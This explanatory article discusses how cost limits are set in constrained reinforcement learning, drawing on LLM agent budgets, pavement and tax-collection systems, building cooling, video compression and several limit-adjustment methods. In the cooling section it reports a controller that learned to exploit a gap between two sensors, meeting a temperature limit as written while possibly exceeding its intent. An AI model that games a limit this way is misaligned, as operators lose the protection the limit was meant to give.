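Training compares eight attempts at the same task under the same budget and favours the better ones. If all eight go over budget and fail, Rate's flat penalty lowers every score equally and the agent learns nothing, whereas Dual's growing penalty still favours the attempts that went over by less. Gate's advantage over Trunc suggests that agents learn more when they can finish an episode that has gone over budget. Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance but lower success, perhaps because it made agents hesitate near the limit. Most of these comparisons come from one training run per rule, so the 0.4-point gap between Dual and Gate is little evidence that one is better than the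 other.

The agents' skill carried over to new budgets and tasks. In AppWorld, they kept much of their advantage at budgets between the six they had trained on, and at step and call budgets beyond them. On harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, the larger model's success kept rising as the step budget grew past 29, the largest used in training. Lamb and colleagues also tested the agents, without retraining, on 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios from the ASTRA benchmark, with budgets of 2 to 14 steps. Success again rose with the budget and then levelled off, and the better rules kept most of their lead. This is good evidence that the agents learned more than a fixed habit for each of the six training budgets. But ASTRA used the same coding interface, and the prompts advised agents to combine calls, so some of the adaptation may come from that advice.

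### Where a resource limit differs from a safety limit

Software can count tokens exactly and stop an agent when it reaches its budget. Lamb and colleagues recommend such a cut-off wherever a budget is strict, because none of their agents stayed within budget every time. A cut-off for harmful replies must first detect the harm, and a filter that relies on the cost model to do this will repeat that model's mistakes.

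Tokens saved on an easy question can also be used on a hard one, so a limit on average use suits a monthly bill. It suits waiting time less well, because a fast reply to one user does not help another who is waiting. Avoiding harm in one task does not offset causing it in another. Lamb and colleagues took a related precaution with Rate and Dual by aiming to keep at most 5% of episodes over budget at each budget separately, so that agents could not make up for breaking tight budgets by keeping to generous ones.

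Tokens also cost money. If a multiplier implies that 1,000 more tokens per question would raise accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, a developer can compare that gain with the cost of the tokens. When the price is known in advance, a fixed penalty is a reasonable choice and a limit may be unnecessary. Harm has no such price, so someone has to decide how much of it to allow.

Lamb and colleagues capped the penalties in Rate and Dual so that finishing a task over budget never scores worse than failing within it. The cap is sensible when the excess is a few extra steps. If the budget limited harm instead, the same cap would ensure that a harmful answer never scores worse than a harmless failure to help.

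## Limits in deployed systems

Researchers can train a simulated robot at ten cost limits and compare the results, but a tax office or highway department usually runs one system at a time, with limits that come partly from its budget and the law. Detailed public accounts cover four deployed systems, which planned road repairs in Arizona, collected taxes in New York, cooled buildings at two sites and compressed videos for YouTube.

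### Road standards in Arizona and Washington

In 1980 Arizona's transportation department began using a mathematical model to plan highway repairs. The model, described in *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982), produces a maintenance policy for each mile of a 7,400-mile network. It assigns every mile to one of 120 condition states, mainly according to roughness and cracking, and treats wear and repair as random moves between states. According to a later account, *20/30 Hindsight* (1996), a linear programme minimises the total cost of keeping the network at specified standards. A stricter standard therefore raises the cost rather than lowering a reward.

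The standards described in the Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983) set a minimum share of roads that must have acceptable roughness and cracking, and a maximum share that may have unacceptable levels. Both shares vary with traffic. To define roughness, the department had a panel rate roads from 0 to 5 and matched the ratings to readings from a meter in a survey vehicle. It then classed readings below 165 inches per mile as desirable and those of 256 or more as undesirable. These cut-offs are the hazard definition, and the required shares are the limits. Raising the lower cut-off to 175 would bring more miles up to standard without any repairs.

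Golabi and colleagues report that the system saved $14 million in its first year, almost a third of the state's preservation budget. They forecast savings of $101 million over the next four years. The $14 million came from better planning and does not measure the cost of a stricter standard, which would require spending figures at two standards.

Washington State's planning program does provide such figures, although they are forecasts. The program rates each road out of 100 and uses two levels, one at which the state should repair the road and one at which it must. For one 2.9-mile stretch of highway, these levels were 70 and 50. The program predicted that the rating would reach 70 in 1984, about 60 in 1985 and 50 in 1986. It then compared the costs of different repair dates over 20 years. The table shows the two cheapest plans in the published printout, which use the same thin resurfacing:

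| | First resurfacing in 1984 | First resurfacing in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating when work starts | about 70 | about 60 |
| Routine maintenance | $27,999 | $31,930 |
| Construction | $458,887 | $452,691 |
| Traffic interruption | $40,685 | $41,189 |
| Costs to road users | $321,859 | $322,760 |
| Value left after 20 years | −$15,777 | −$31,555 |
| Total | $833,653 | $817,015 |

The 1985 plan is the cheapest in the printout. If the state had required a minimum rating of 70, it would have had to choose the 1984 plan instead. The implied price of the stricter standard is:

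($833,653 − $817,015) / (70 − 60) ≈ $1,660 per rating point

However, $15,778 of the $16,638 difference comes from the value the program assigns to the road surface at the end of the 20 years. Without that item, the price would be about $86 per point. Because the price depends so heavily on an accounting convention, it is a poor guide to what the standard should be.

The budget also limited how many of the repairs called for by the condition levels could be made. In one Washington district, the program listed $57 million of repairs for 1981, covering 550 of 1,174 miles. The Federal Highway Administration notes that the full list of such repairs far exceeded the state's money and staff, so planners cut it down. They could set a budget or a required level of service, or change the "should" and "must" levels, and see which projects remained.

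### Staff hours and legal rules in New York

New York State's tax department collects over $1 billion a year in overdue taxes. In December 2009 it began using a system that recommends the next action for each debtor, such as a letter, phone call or visit. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the method. The reward is the money collected over the long term, and the system learns from past cases how much each action is likely to bring in. A linear programme then divides the available actions among groups of similar debtors.

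Each office has a limit on staff hours per day. The limits must hold at all times, so the system can't offset an overloaded week against a quiet one. The department also sets a daily cap on each action. A warrant here is a legal claim on a debtor's assets, and a levy takes money from a third party such as a bank. The last column multiplies the first two:

| Action | Staff hours each | Daily cap | Hours needed to reach the cap |
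|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | 0.14 | 2,000 | 280 |
| Warrant | 0.01 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Levy | 0.09 | 5,000 | 450 |
| Income execution (taking money from wages) | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Field visit | 0.625 | 5,000 | 3,125 |

Some of these caps probably have no effect. Only district offices make field visits, and the four offices that Abe and colleagues list have 375 hours a day between them, enough for 600 visits. The cap on income executions is very different. Ten income executions take about six minutes of staff time, so a shortage of staff cannot explain the cap.

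A project team of 5 to 15 people representing the system's users oversaw the setting of these limits. Abe and colleagues estimated the hours per action from historical data but do not explain how the team chose the caps. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) says only that some bounds reflect how many actions of a given type people consider reasonable in a given period.

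The system also follows about 300 legal and business rules. For example, state law requires a warrant before any levy, and no software setting can change that. The system therefore has to value a warrant partly by the levies it makes possible later. The rule against writing to a debtor who has an active promise to pay within 30 days looks more like department policy.

Miller and colleagues report that collections rose by $83 million, or 8.2%, between 2009 and 2010. Collections normally grew by 2% to 4% a year, or about $20 million to $40 million, so the rise exceeded usual growth by $43 million to $63 million. Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40 million to $50 million, and they had expected the economy and a staff shortage to hold collections down. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

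The shortage also tightened one of the limits. The department could not replace people who left in 2010, and staffing did not return to expected levels until October, particularly in the call centre. Revenue rose anyway. It would be wrong to conclude that staff hours had no value, because the department had changed its method of choosing cases at about the same time. (A linear programme normally produces a shadow price for each limit as a by-product, so the department could have obtained an estimate of what an extra hour was worth. Neither account of the deployment reports one.)

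Similarly, the department issued 9% fewer warrants and collected 22% more per warrant, which implies about 11% more revenue from warrants (0.91 × 1.22 ≈ 1.11). Dividing the change in revenue by the change in warrants would give a negative price, as if each extra warrant lost money. More likely, the old rules had sent many warrants to the wrong debtors. Like the Alpaca language model, the department probably started well inside its return–cost frontier.

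### Cooling limits stricter than past practice

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-control systems. A learned controller ran the chilled-water plant for several buildings on a university campus and for a complex of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, to minimise energy use.

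The team worked with Trane and the buildings' managers to draw up 59 limits on the settings and 24 on sensor readings. The controller can always obey a limit on its settings by discarding any option that breaks it, but it needs a forecast to obey a limit on a sensor reading. Ten neural networks predict the highest or lowest reading over the next 15 minutes, and the controller discards an option if the average prediction comes within one standard deviation of the limit. The safety margin is therefore wider when the networks disagree.

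Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from people, which supports one of the main arguments for limits. Penalties might otherwise have seemed a natural choice, since small violations of the sensor limits were acceptable. Limits were not easy to get either, because building managers had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance as a set of inequalities, though they could recognise one when they saw it.

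The first list was too strict, and the team discovered this in three ways:

- Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Control then went back to the plant's older, rule-based controller while the team worked out which limits were incompatible.
- The older controller sometimes took actions that the limits barred the new one from taking, and that the new one would otherwise have chosen. The team relaxed those limits with Trane.
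- Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers broke them.

The managers had not been running their buildings within these limits. Past practice isn't necessarily safe, but when a proposed limit rules out something an operator does regularly, either the limit or the practice needs to change.

The effect of a limit also depends on the sensor that measures it. In one case, the water supply could be no warmer than 45°F according to a main sensor, but a sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45°F and met the limit as written. If the chiller's sensor was the correct one, the limit actually allowed water at 47°F.

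The team measured savings by alternating daily between the new and old controllers for three months at each site and comparing hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The new controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it met the sensor limits about as often as the old one. It saved less in hot weather and at high demand. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the machines were running close to capacity, which left the controller fewer choices.

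Luo and colleagues do not report energy use before and after they relaxed each limit, so the trials do not show how much energy use changed per degree or any other unit. They say the weather varied too much and the trials were too short to test individual changes to the system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that the evidence comes from two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

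### A bitrate target for each video

Video services need good picture quality without using too much data. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) adapted MuZero, a DeepMind program that had mastered chess and Go, to decide how heavily to compress each frame. The reward is picture quality, measured by how closely the compressed video matches the original, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB). The limit is a target bitrate, the amount of data per second, which the user sets for each video. Mandhane and colleagues used targets from 256 to 768 kilobits per second (kbps).

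The first attempt used a Lagrangian method, but no single multiplier suited every video and target. Extra data improves a fast-moving sports clip more than a shot of someone talking, so the two need different multipliers. The agent trained this way came within 5% of its target in under 1% of tests and needed about three and a half times as much data as the standard software to reach the same quality.

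Their solution was to have the agent compete against its own past results on the same video and target. If the latest attempt or the past average is over the target, the agent wins by exceeding it less than before. Once both are within the target, it wins by improving the picture. Mandhane and colleagues tested this agent, and a second version with an added reward for saving data, on 3,062 five-second clips at nine targets each:

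| Method | Over target | More than 5% over | Within 5% of target | Average data saved at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software | 64% | 6.1% | 71% | – |
| Self-competition | 20% | 2.0% | 84% | 4.7% |
| Self-competition with reward for saving data | 16% | 2.3% | 70% | 6.3% |

The second version values each kbps below the target at 0.005 dB. Mandhane and colleagues chose this number because it is roughly the average slope of quality against bitrate in their training videos, which makes it an implied price for the limit:

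100 kbps × 0.005 dB per kbps = 0.5 dB

Raising the target bitrate by 100 kbps improves quality by about 0.5 dB on average, which reduces the picture's mean squared error by about 11%. Quality normally rises more slowly as bitrate increases, so the gain is probably larger near 256 kbps and smaller near 768 kbps. The 0.5 dB estimate comes from test encodings, not from YouTube's live service.

This penalty gives the agent a reason to stop below its target when more data would bring little improvement. Adding it saved more data, and fewer videos finished close to their targets. Britain's safety regulator also combines a limit with a penalty below it for industrial risks.

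DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports that MuZero was deployed on part of YouTube's live traffic and reduced bitrate by an average of 4%. It does not explain how YouTube chose its targets. Google DeepMind (2023) repeated the 4% figure and had by then extended the work to decisions about how to group and reference frames.

### Which limits could designers move?

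The limits in these systems differ in who could have changed them:

| Limit | What fixes it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of chillers and pumps | Physics of the installed equipment | The owner, by replacing equipment |
| A warrant before any levy | State law | Legislators |
| Staff hours | Budget and hiring | Tax department managers, slowly |
| Daily caps on collection actions | Department policy | The project team |
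| Cooling limits on settings and readings | Negotiation with Trane and building managers | The same people, during the trial |
| Required share of good roads | State policy and funding | The transportation department, within its budget |
| Target bitrate | User's choice | The user, for each video |

Contracts play a limited role here. The closest thing to a contractual limit is New York's rule about promises to pay, under which the department honours an arrangement with the debtor. The department could presumably change this rule for future cases more easily than it could go back on arrangements it had already accepted.

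Some limits that look physical are partly a matter of judgement. The cooling controller could not turn chillers on and off more than once every two hours, because frequent switching is bad for the equipment. The wear presumably builds up gradually, so someone could have chosen 90 minutes instead. The lowest chilled-water setting, 40°F, was also eight degrees above freezing. A designer who treats every equipment limit as purely physical may overlook how much of it is margin.

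### Savings are not prices

The headline results for all four systems compare a new method with an older one. They measure how much closer the new method came to the frontier, or how far it exceeded what the old method could achieve. Measuring how much a limit reduces performance requires running the same method at two limits. The cooling team's daily alternation would have suited this well. If the controller had run with a limit of 45°F one day and 46°F the next for three months, the difference in energy use would have shown the effect of changing the limit by one degree, provided the limit was constraining the controller.

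Operators have good reasons not to run such tests. A tax office cannot easily relax its limits for half its debtors to measure the effect, and the effects of a different road standard may take years to appear. Even a completed test would measure the value of relaxing a limit only under the conditions at the time. The cooling controller's savings changed with the weather, and the value of relaxing a temperature limit probably does too.

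The published cases are also skewed towards successes. People who built or commissioned the systems wrote most of these accounts, and Miller and colleagues' article was published in connection with the Franz Edelman Award, a prize for achievement in operations research. Luo and colleagues and Mandhane and colleagues do report failures, including limits that left no permitted action and a Lagrangian agent that wasted most of its data allowance, but both projects overcame them. An operator who abandons a controller because its limits prevent any savings has much less reason to publish, so limits that make a system useless are probably more common than these cases suggest.

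## Methods for choosing a limit or leaving it adjustable

Designers fixed most of the limits described so far before they knew how much reward each one would remove. They can avoid this in several ways. Training can loosen a provisional limit when keeping it would lose too much reward, or one policy can learn to follow whatever limit an operator later requests. Software can also estimate a limit from examples of acceptable behaviour. The simplest option is to measure how much reward an agent can earn under each limit before choosing one.

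### Relaxing a limit at a stated price

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from a nominal limit that may be too strict, or even impossible to meet. The designer also supplies a relaxation cost h(u), which is the amount of reward that would justify raising the limit by u. Training then chooses the policy and the relaxation together. For a limit on cost, the problem is:

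maximise R(π) − h(u) over π and u, subject to C(π) ≤ d + u

Raising the limit slightly increases reward by λ per unit of cost allowed, where λ is the multiplier at the current limit, and increases the relaxation cost by h′(u) per unit. Relaxing the limit is worthwhile while λ is larger than h′(u), up to the point where the two are equal. Because the frontier is concave, λ never rises as the limit loosens. If h is convex, h′(u) never falls, so the two meet. Ding and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium.

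If the three-route delivery robot has a nominal limit of 1 and a relaxation cost of u²/2, then h′(u) = u. Between limits of 1 and 3, each extra unit of cost gains 3 units of reward, while the marginal relaxation cost rises only from 0 to 2, so the robot relaxes its limit to 3. Another unit would add 0.5 to the reward but more than 2 to the relaxation cost, so the robot stops at u = 2. Its reward is 10, or 8 after subtracting the relaxation cost, compared with 4 at the nominal limit.

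The result depends on the price. With a relaxation cost of αu²/2, the robot ends up here:

| Price α | Relaxation u | Final limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 to 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

A sixfold range of trade-off rates leads to the same limit of 3 because the frontier has a kink there. On a smoothly curved frontier, every change in the rate would move the limit.

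The training procedure adds one update to the usual Lagrangian method. After each policy update, with a step size η:

new u = u + η (λ − h′(u))

new λ = max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d − u))

Under an ordinary limit that no policy can meet, the penalty weight λ would keep rising. Here a rising λ also raises the relaxation u, until the relaxed limit becomes achievable. Ding and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward and the average violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T iterations. The policy may still oscillate, so they add a variant that evaluates each update at a predicted next point, and prove that its latest policy converges.

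Both algorithms were tested on small problems with impossible requirements. In a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions, the agent had to reach a total of 8 on a quantity that no policy could raise above about 5.56. Higher penalties for relaxing the requirement led to less relaxation, and at the lowest of three penalties the simpler algorithm kept oscillating while the variant settled. In the three-location monitoring task described earlier, the agent had to spend at least 70% of its time at one site and 75% at another, with later steps counting for less. Both algorithms relaxed the two requirements by different amounts.

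In a larger version on a 10 × 10 grid, an agent that could not relax its requirements never visited the area where it was meant to spend its remaining time. The resilient agent covered all three areas and earned more reward. This is good evidence that the algorithms can find a workable compromise, but the experimenters tried a range of settings for h, so it is not evidence that h is easier to choose than d.

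### Does the price only replace the limit?

To some extent, the designer has swapped one unknown number for another. An agent never gains by relaxing its limit further than it needs to, so for costs above d the problem is the same as maximising R(π) − h(C(π) − d). The relaxation cost is therefore a penalty on the average excess, though it behaves better than a fixed weight on cost. At α = 3 the robot settles on an even mixture of long and middle trips, and no fixed weight could make that mixture the unique optimum.

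A more serious worry is that training may relax a limit that someone meant to be firm. All the experiments used relaxation costs proportional to u², which have zero slope at u = 0. A small relaxation therefore adds almost nothing to the cost, so training relaxes any nominal limit with a positive shadow price at least slightly, however large α is. A designer can prevent this by choosing a relaxation cost with a steep slope at u = 0. With h(u) = 4u + u²/2, the robot stays at its nominal limit of 1, because no relaxation gains more than 3 per unit. The designer can also exclude a firm limit from relaxation.

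This reply works, but choosing a steep enough slope requires some idea of the shadow price, which the designer may not have. The method seems most useful when several negotiable limits conflict. The cooling controller described earlier sometimes had no permitted action because its limits were incompatible, and stated prices would have determined which limit to relax.

Poor training can also loosen the limit. Suppose α is 0.25 and the robot never discovers the middle route. Mixing long and short trips gains about 1.33 units of reward per unit of cost, so relaxation continues until 0.25u = 1.33, which gives a limit of about 6.3. A well-trained robot would have stopped at 3, so the poorly trained one gets more than twice the cost allowance. A large relaxation is therefore a reason to check the training before accepting the new limit.

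### One policy for many limits

A limit-conditioned policy takes the cost limit as an input, so the operator can set or change the limit after training. A car could use one limit on an empty highway and a stricter one in a crowded city. The difficulty is getting the policy to obey limits that were not used in training.

An early method for control tasks comes from *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which calls it CCPO. It estimates future reward and future cost with functions of the form:

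Q(s, a, d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

Here ψ(s, a) is a list of features of the situation and the action, and z(d) is a list of weights that depends only on the limit. If the weights change smoothly with d, data from a few limits can supply estimates for the limits in between. For each limit, CCPO reweights the current policy's actions by the exponential of estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, as in the formula for language models above. It then trains one network to imitate the reweighted policies.

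The researchers collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the result at 13 limits from 10 to 70. They also tried two simpler approaches. One added the limit as an ordinary input to a standard algorithm, SAC with a multiplier. The other trained separate TRPO policies and blended the outputs of the two with the nearest limits. The table shows the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit, at the ten limits not used for training:

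| Task | CCPO | Limit as an ordinary input | Blended policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball circles | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Car circles | 1.5 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Drone circles | 0.5 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| Drone runs | 0.3 | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Ant runs | 3.3 | 7.8 | 0.03 |

CCPO followed unseen limits much more closely than blending did in four of the five tasks. In the ant task, blending was safer but earned about 8% less reward. Using six training limits instead of three reduced the blended policies' average excess across four tasks only from 16.7 to 12.5, so the gaps between training limits were not their main problem.

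To meet an intermediate limit on average cost, an operator can pick one of two policies trained at different limits at random before each episode, as with the hoppers described earlier. This can't reach limits outside the range of the trained policies, and it doesn't help when the limit applies to every episode. Blending the two policies' outputs works poorly because the average of a left turn and a right turn may lead straight into an obstacle.

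None of the CCPO tests used a limit below 10, where an excess of 3 would matter much more than it does at 70.

### Checking actions against the remaining budget

A more recent method separates the safety requirement from the search for reward. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train agents from recorded data in three steps:

1. Ignore reward and estimate Q*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s.
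2. Give the agent a budget, and allow only actions for which Q*(s, a) is within that budget.
3. Train the agent to maximise reward using allowed actions, with budgets drawn at random so that it learns to handle all of them.

The budget also needs a rule for what happens after each step. If nothing is random, the agent can subtract the cost it has just incurred. If outcomes are random, Brahmanage and Kumar use a different rule, which without discounting is:

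new budget = V*(s′) + (old budget − Q*(s, a))

V*(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the state the agent actually reached, and the term in brackets is its spare budget. In the earlier example, a robot makes two trips a shift with a limit of 10. The short route costs 7 or 3 with equal probability, and the cheapest route costs 1. If the robot takes the short route first, the lowest expected cost for the shift, Q*, is 5 + 1 = 6, which leaves 4 to spare. Its new budget is 1 + 4 = 5 whether the first trip cost 7 or 3, so it can take the short route again. Some shifts will cost 14, but the average is 10.

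Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy restricted to allowed actions meets the limit on expected cost, provided the estimates of Q* are exact. The rule can be stricter than necessary. If the three-route robot makes a single trip with a limit of 5, the rule excludes the short route, which has a cost of 7, so the robot always takes the middle route and earns 10. The best policy under an average limit would mix the short and middle routes and earn 11. The loss shrinks over longer episodes, where the agent can use any allowance left over from earlier steps.

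The method kept average cost within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, which none of the four other adjustable methods did. Its average cost was 57% of the limit in Safety Gym tasks, 67% in a second suite and 81% in a driving simulator. On average, then, the agents complied with the limits but did not track them closely. Because these figures are averages over three limits per task, they do not show whether the agents complied at each limit.

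### Agents that learn a new task under a limit

An in-context agent adapts to an unfamiliar task by reading the record of its own earlier attempts, while its network stays fixed. It has to stay within the limit while it is still learning where the hazards are. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCARED, a method for training agents to do this. The agent's input includes the cost it may still incur in the current episode. Training penalises only episodes whose expected cost exceeds the limit and adjusts a single multiplier according to the worst of them, so low-cost episodes cannot offset high-cost ones.

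In one environment, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and sees only its own position. It discovers the 25 obstacles by stepping on them, and each step onto an obstacle adds 1 to its cost. The training maps placed the goal and obstacles mostly near the centre, and the test maps placed them mostly near the edges. Moeini and colleagues tested 100 limits in each environment, from 1 to 10 in the grid, 10 to 50 in navigation tasks and 0 to 5 in running tasks. Return rose with the limit. The highest cost of any episode followed the limit closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it.

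This test is demanding because it covers the worst episode and unfamiliar maps. But an agent can come close to its limit in one episode and stay far below it in the rest. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that SCARED was too cautious in the grid. At a limit near 1, SCARED's total return stayed below 10, while the new method's return exceeded 40 and the method still stayed within the limit.

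The new method places a filter called Q-Barrier between the SCARED policy and its actions. Several networks predict the future cost of each action, and the filter uses the highest prediction. If this exceeds the remaining budget by x, the filter multiplies the action's weight by e⁻ˣ. An action predicted to overspend by 2 keeps about 14% of its weight. Averaged over the limits tested, the filter changed SCARED's results as follows:

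| Environment | Change in total return | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | +54% | −44% |
| Point robot | +36% | −2% |
| Car | +10% | −1% |
| Ant | +31% | −74% |
| Cheetah | −39% | −81% |

The cheetah lost return probably because the filter's model predicted that environment least accurately, which made it too cautious.

The e⁻ˣ rule helps explain why Q-Barrier's violations were mostly at limits close to zero. The rule never removes an action completely, so the agent still takes some risky actions, and a small error in predicted cost is enough to make it exceed a very small limit. The grid presents a more basic obstacle, because an agent that can detect hazards only by touching them must either incur some cost or hardly explore. Q-Barrier also has a looser target than SCARED, since it limits the average cost over all episodes on a task. With the point robot and the car, Q-Barrier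 had higher costs than SCARED in the first episode or two and made up for them later.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adjusts a multiplier while the agent is in use. The agent first learns by imitating a teacher that searches more widely when it has more budget left. Giving the teacher a different budget for each training history, instead of always the largest, improved return and lowered cost in the grid and cheetah tasks. During use, a multiplier λ makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. It starts at zero and changes after each episode:

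new λ = λ + η (episode cost − d) / d_max, kept between 0 and a fixed maximum

Here d_max is the largest limit in the range. This correction lowered average cost in all five environments and final return in four. When the limit is strict, λ falls much more slowly than it rises, like a multiplier used in training.

Someone still has to choose the limit for a limit-conditioned policy, and Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that this may take domain knowledge or calibration. However, the designer can watch one agent at several limits before deciding.

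### Inferring a limit from behaviour or preferences

If people already do a task acceptably, software could in principle work out their limit from records of what they did. The trouble is that different pairs of cost function and limit can explain the same behaviour. Suppose someone operates the three-route robot and splits its trips evenly between the middle and short routes. Each row below makes that split the best policy, but the rows disagree about what happens when the designer halves the limit:

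| Cost of long, middle and short routes | Limit | Best policy at half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 7 | 5 | 25% long, 75% middle |
| 2, 6 and 14 | 10 | 25% long, 75% middle |
| 0, 2 and 6 | 4 | 100% middle |
| 0, 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 75% middle, 25% short |

The second row only changes the units. In the third row, every cost and the limit are lower by 1, so halving the limit has a different effect. The last row defines the hazard differently, so that only short trips are unsafe. Records made under a single limit are not enough to identify the right row, but records made under a second, stricter limit could rule some rows out.

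The usual solution is to fix one of the two unknowns. If the designer already knows the cost function, the limit is the demonstrator's average cost, as long as the limit binds. Averaging 25 trips of the even split would give an estimate of 5, with a margin of error of about 0.8. If the demonstrator always takes the short route, the designer can infer only that the limit is at least 7. If the demonstrator always takes the middle route, the limit might be exactly 3, or anywhere from 3 to just under 7 if they have to commit to one route.

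Alternatively, the designer can fix the limit and learn the cost function, as Safe RLHF does for language models. The same limit can then allow different levels of true cost, depending on the learned cost function. In the preference experiments by Li, Ruan and Geng described earlier, one method's true cost ended well above the limit and another's well below it. A designer who learns the cost function from data therefore has to recalibrate the limit against true costs, which requires some way to measure them.

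Even a perfect estimate describes what people did, which may not be what they consider safe. Brahmanage and Kumar trained ship-steering agents on about two years of vessel records from the Singapore Strait. In the most congested fifth of the scenarios, the captains had a close-quarters rate of 30%, counting approaches within 555 metres of another vessel. Software that inferred a limit from those records would set it at about 30%, whether or not a port authority would accept that rate. The trained agent's rate was 26%, but it reached its destination in only 88% of trips.

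### Measuring the frontier before choosing

All these methods can be set beside a plainer procedure:

1. Fix the hazard definition, and identify the lowest cost that training can reach and the cost with no limit.
2. Train agents at several limits in between, with enough runs at each to see how much they vary.
3. At each limit, keep the best agent that complies, even if it trained under a stricter limit.
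4. Choose a limit, then test the chosen agent on new episodes, including its worst ones.

Spoor and colleagues measured such frontiers with sweeps, but they used 250 runs per task, more than most designers could manage. A limit-conditioned policy requires much less training because one agent can supply every point. Its curve may lie below that of separately trained agents, so it is worth training one at the chosen limit as a check.

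| Method | What the designer supplies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation at a price | A nominal limit and a price for exceeding it | Poor training loosens the limit |
| Limit-conditioned policy | A range of limits for training, then a limit for each use | Cost exceeds unfamiliar or near-zero limits |
| Inference from data | Examples or comparisons, and either the cost function or the limit | Past practice was not safe enough |
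| Measured frontier | Several training runs, then a judgement | Measured rewards fall short of what is achievable |

Measuring the frontier seems the best default for a single limit in a task that the designer can simulate. The designer does not have to decide in advance how heavily to penalize relaxing the limit, and the people responsible can see what they would give up with each choice. Relaxing limits for a penalty is more useful when there are many limits, because measuring the frontier for five limits with ten values each would require testing 100,000 combinations.

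A designer who sees the rewards on a measured frontier before choosing a limit may talk themselves into a looser one. Where harm is at stake, it makes sense to settle the highest tolerable cost first and use the frontier only to choose a limit below it. If the three-route robot's designer has already ruled out an average cost above 4, the frontier shows that a limit of 3 gives up only half a unit of reward.
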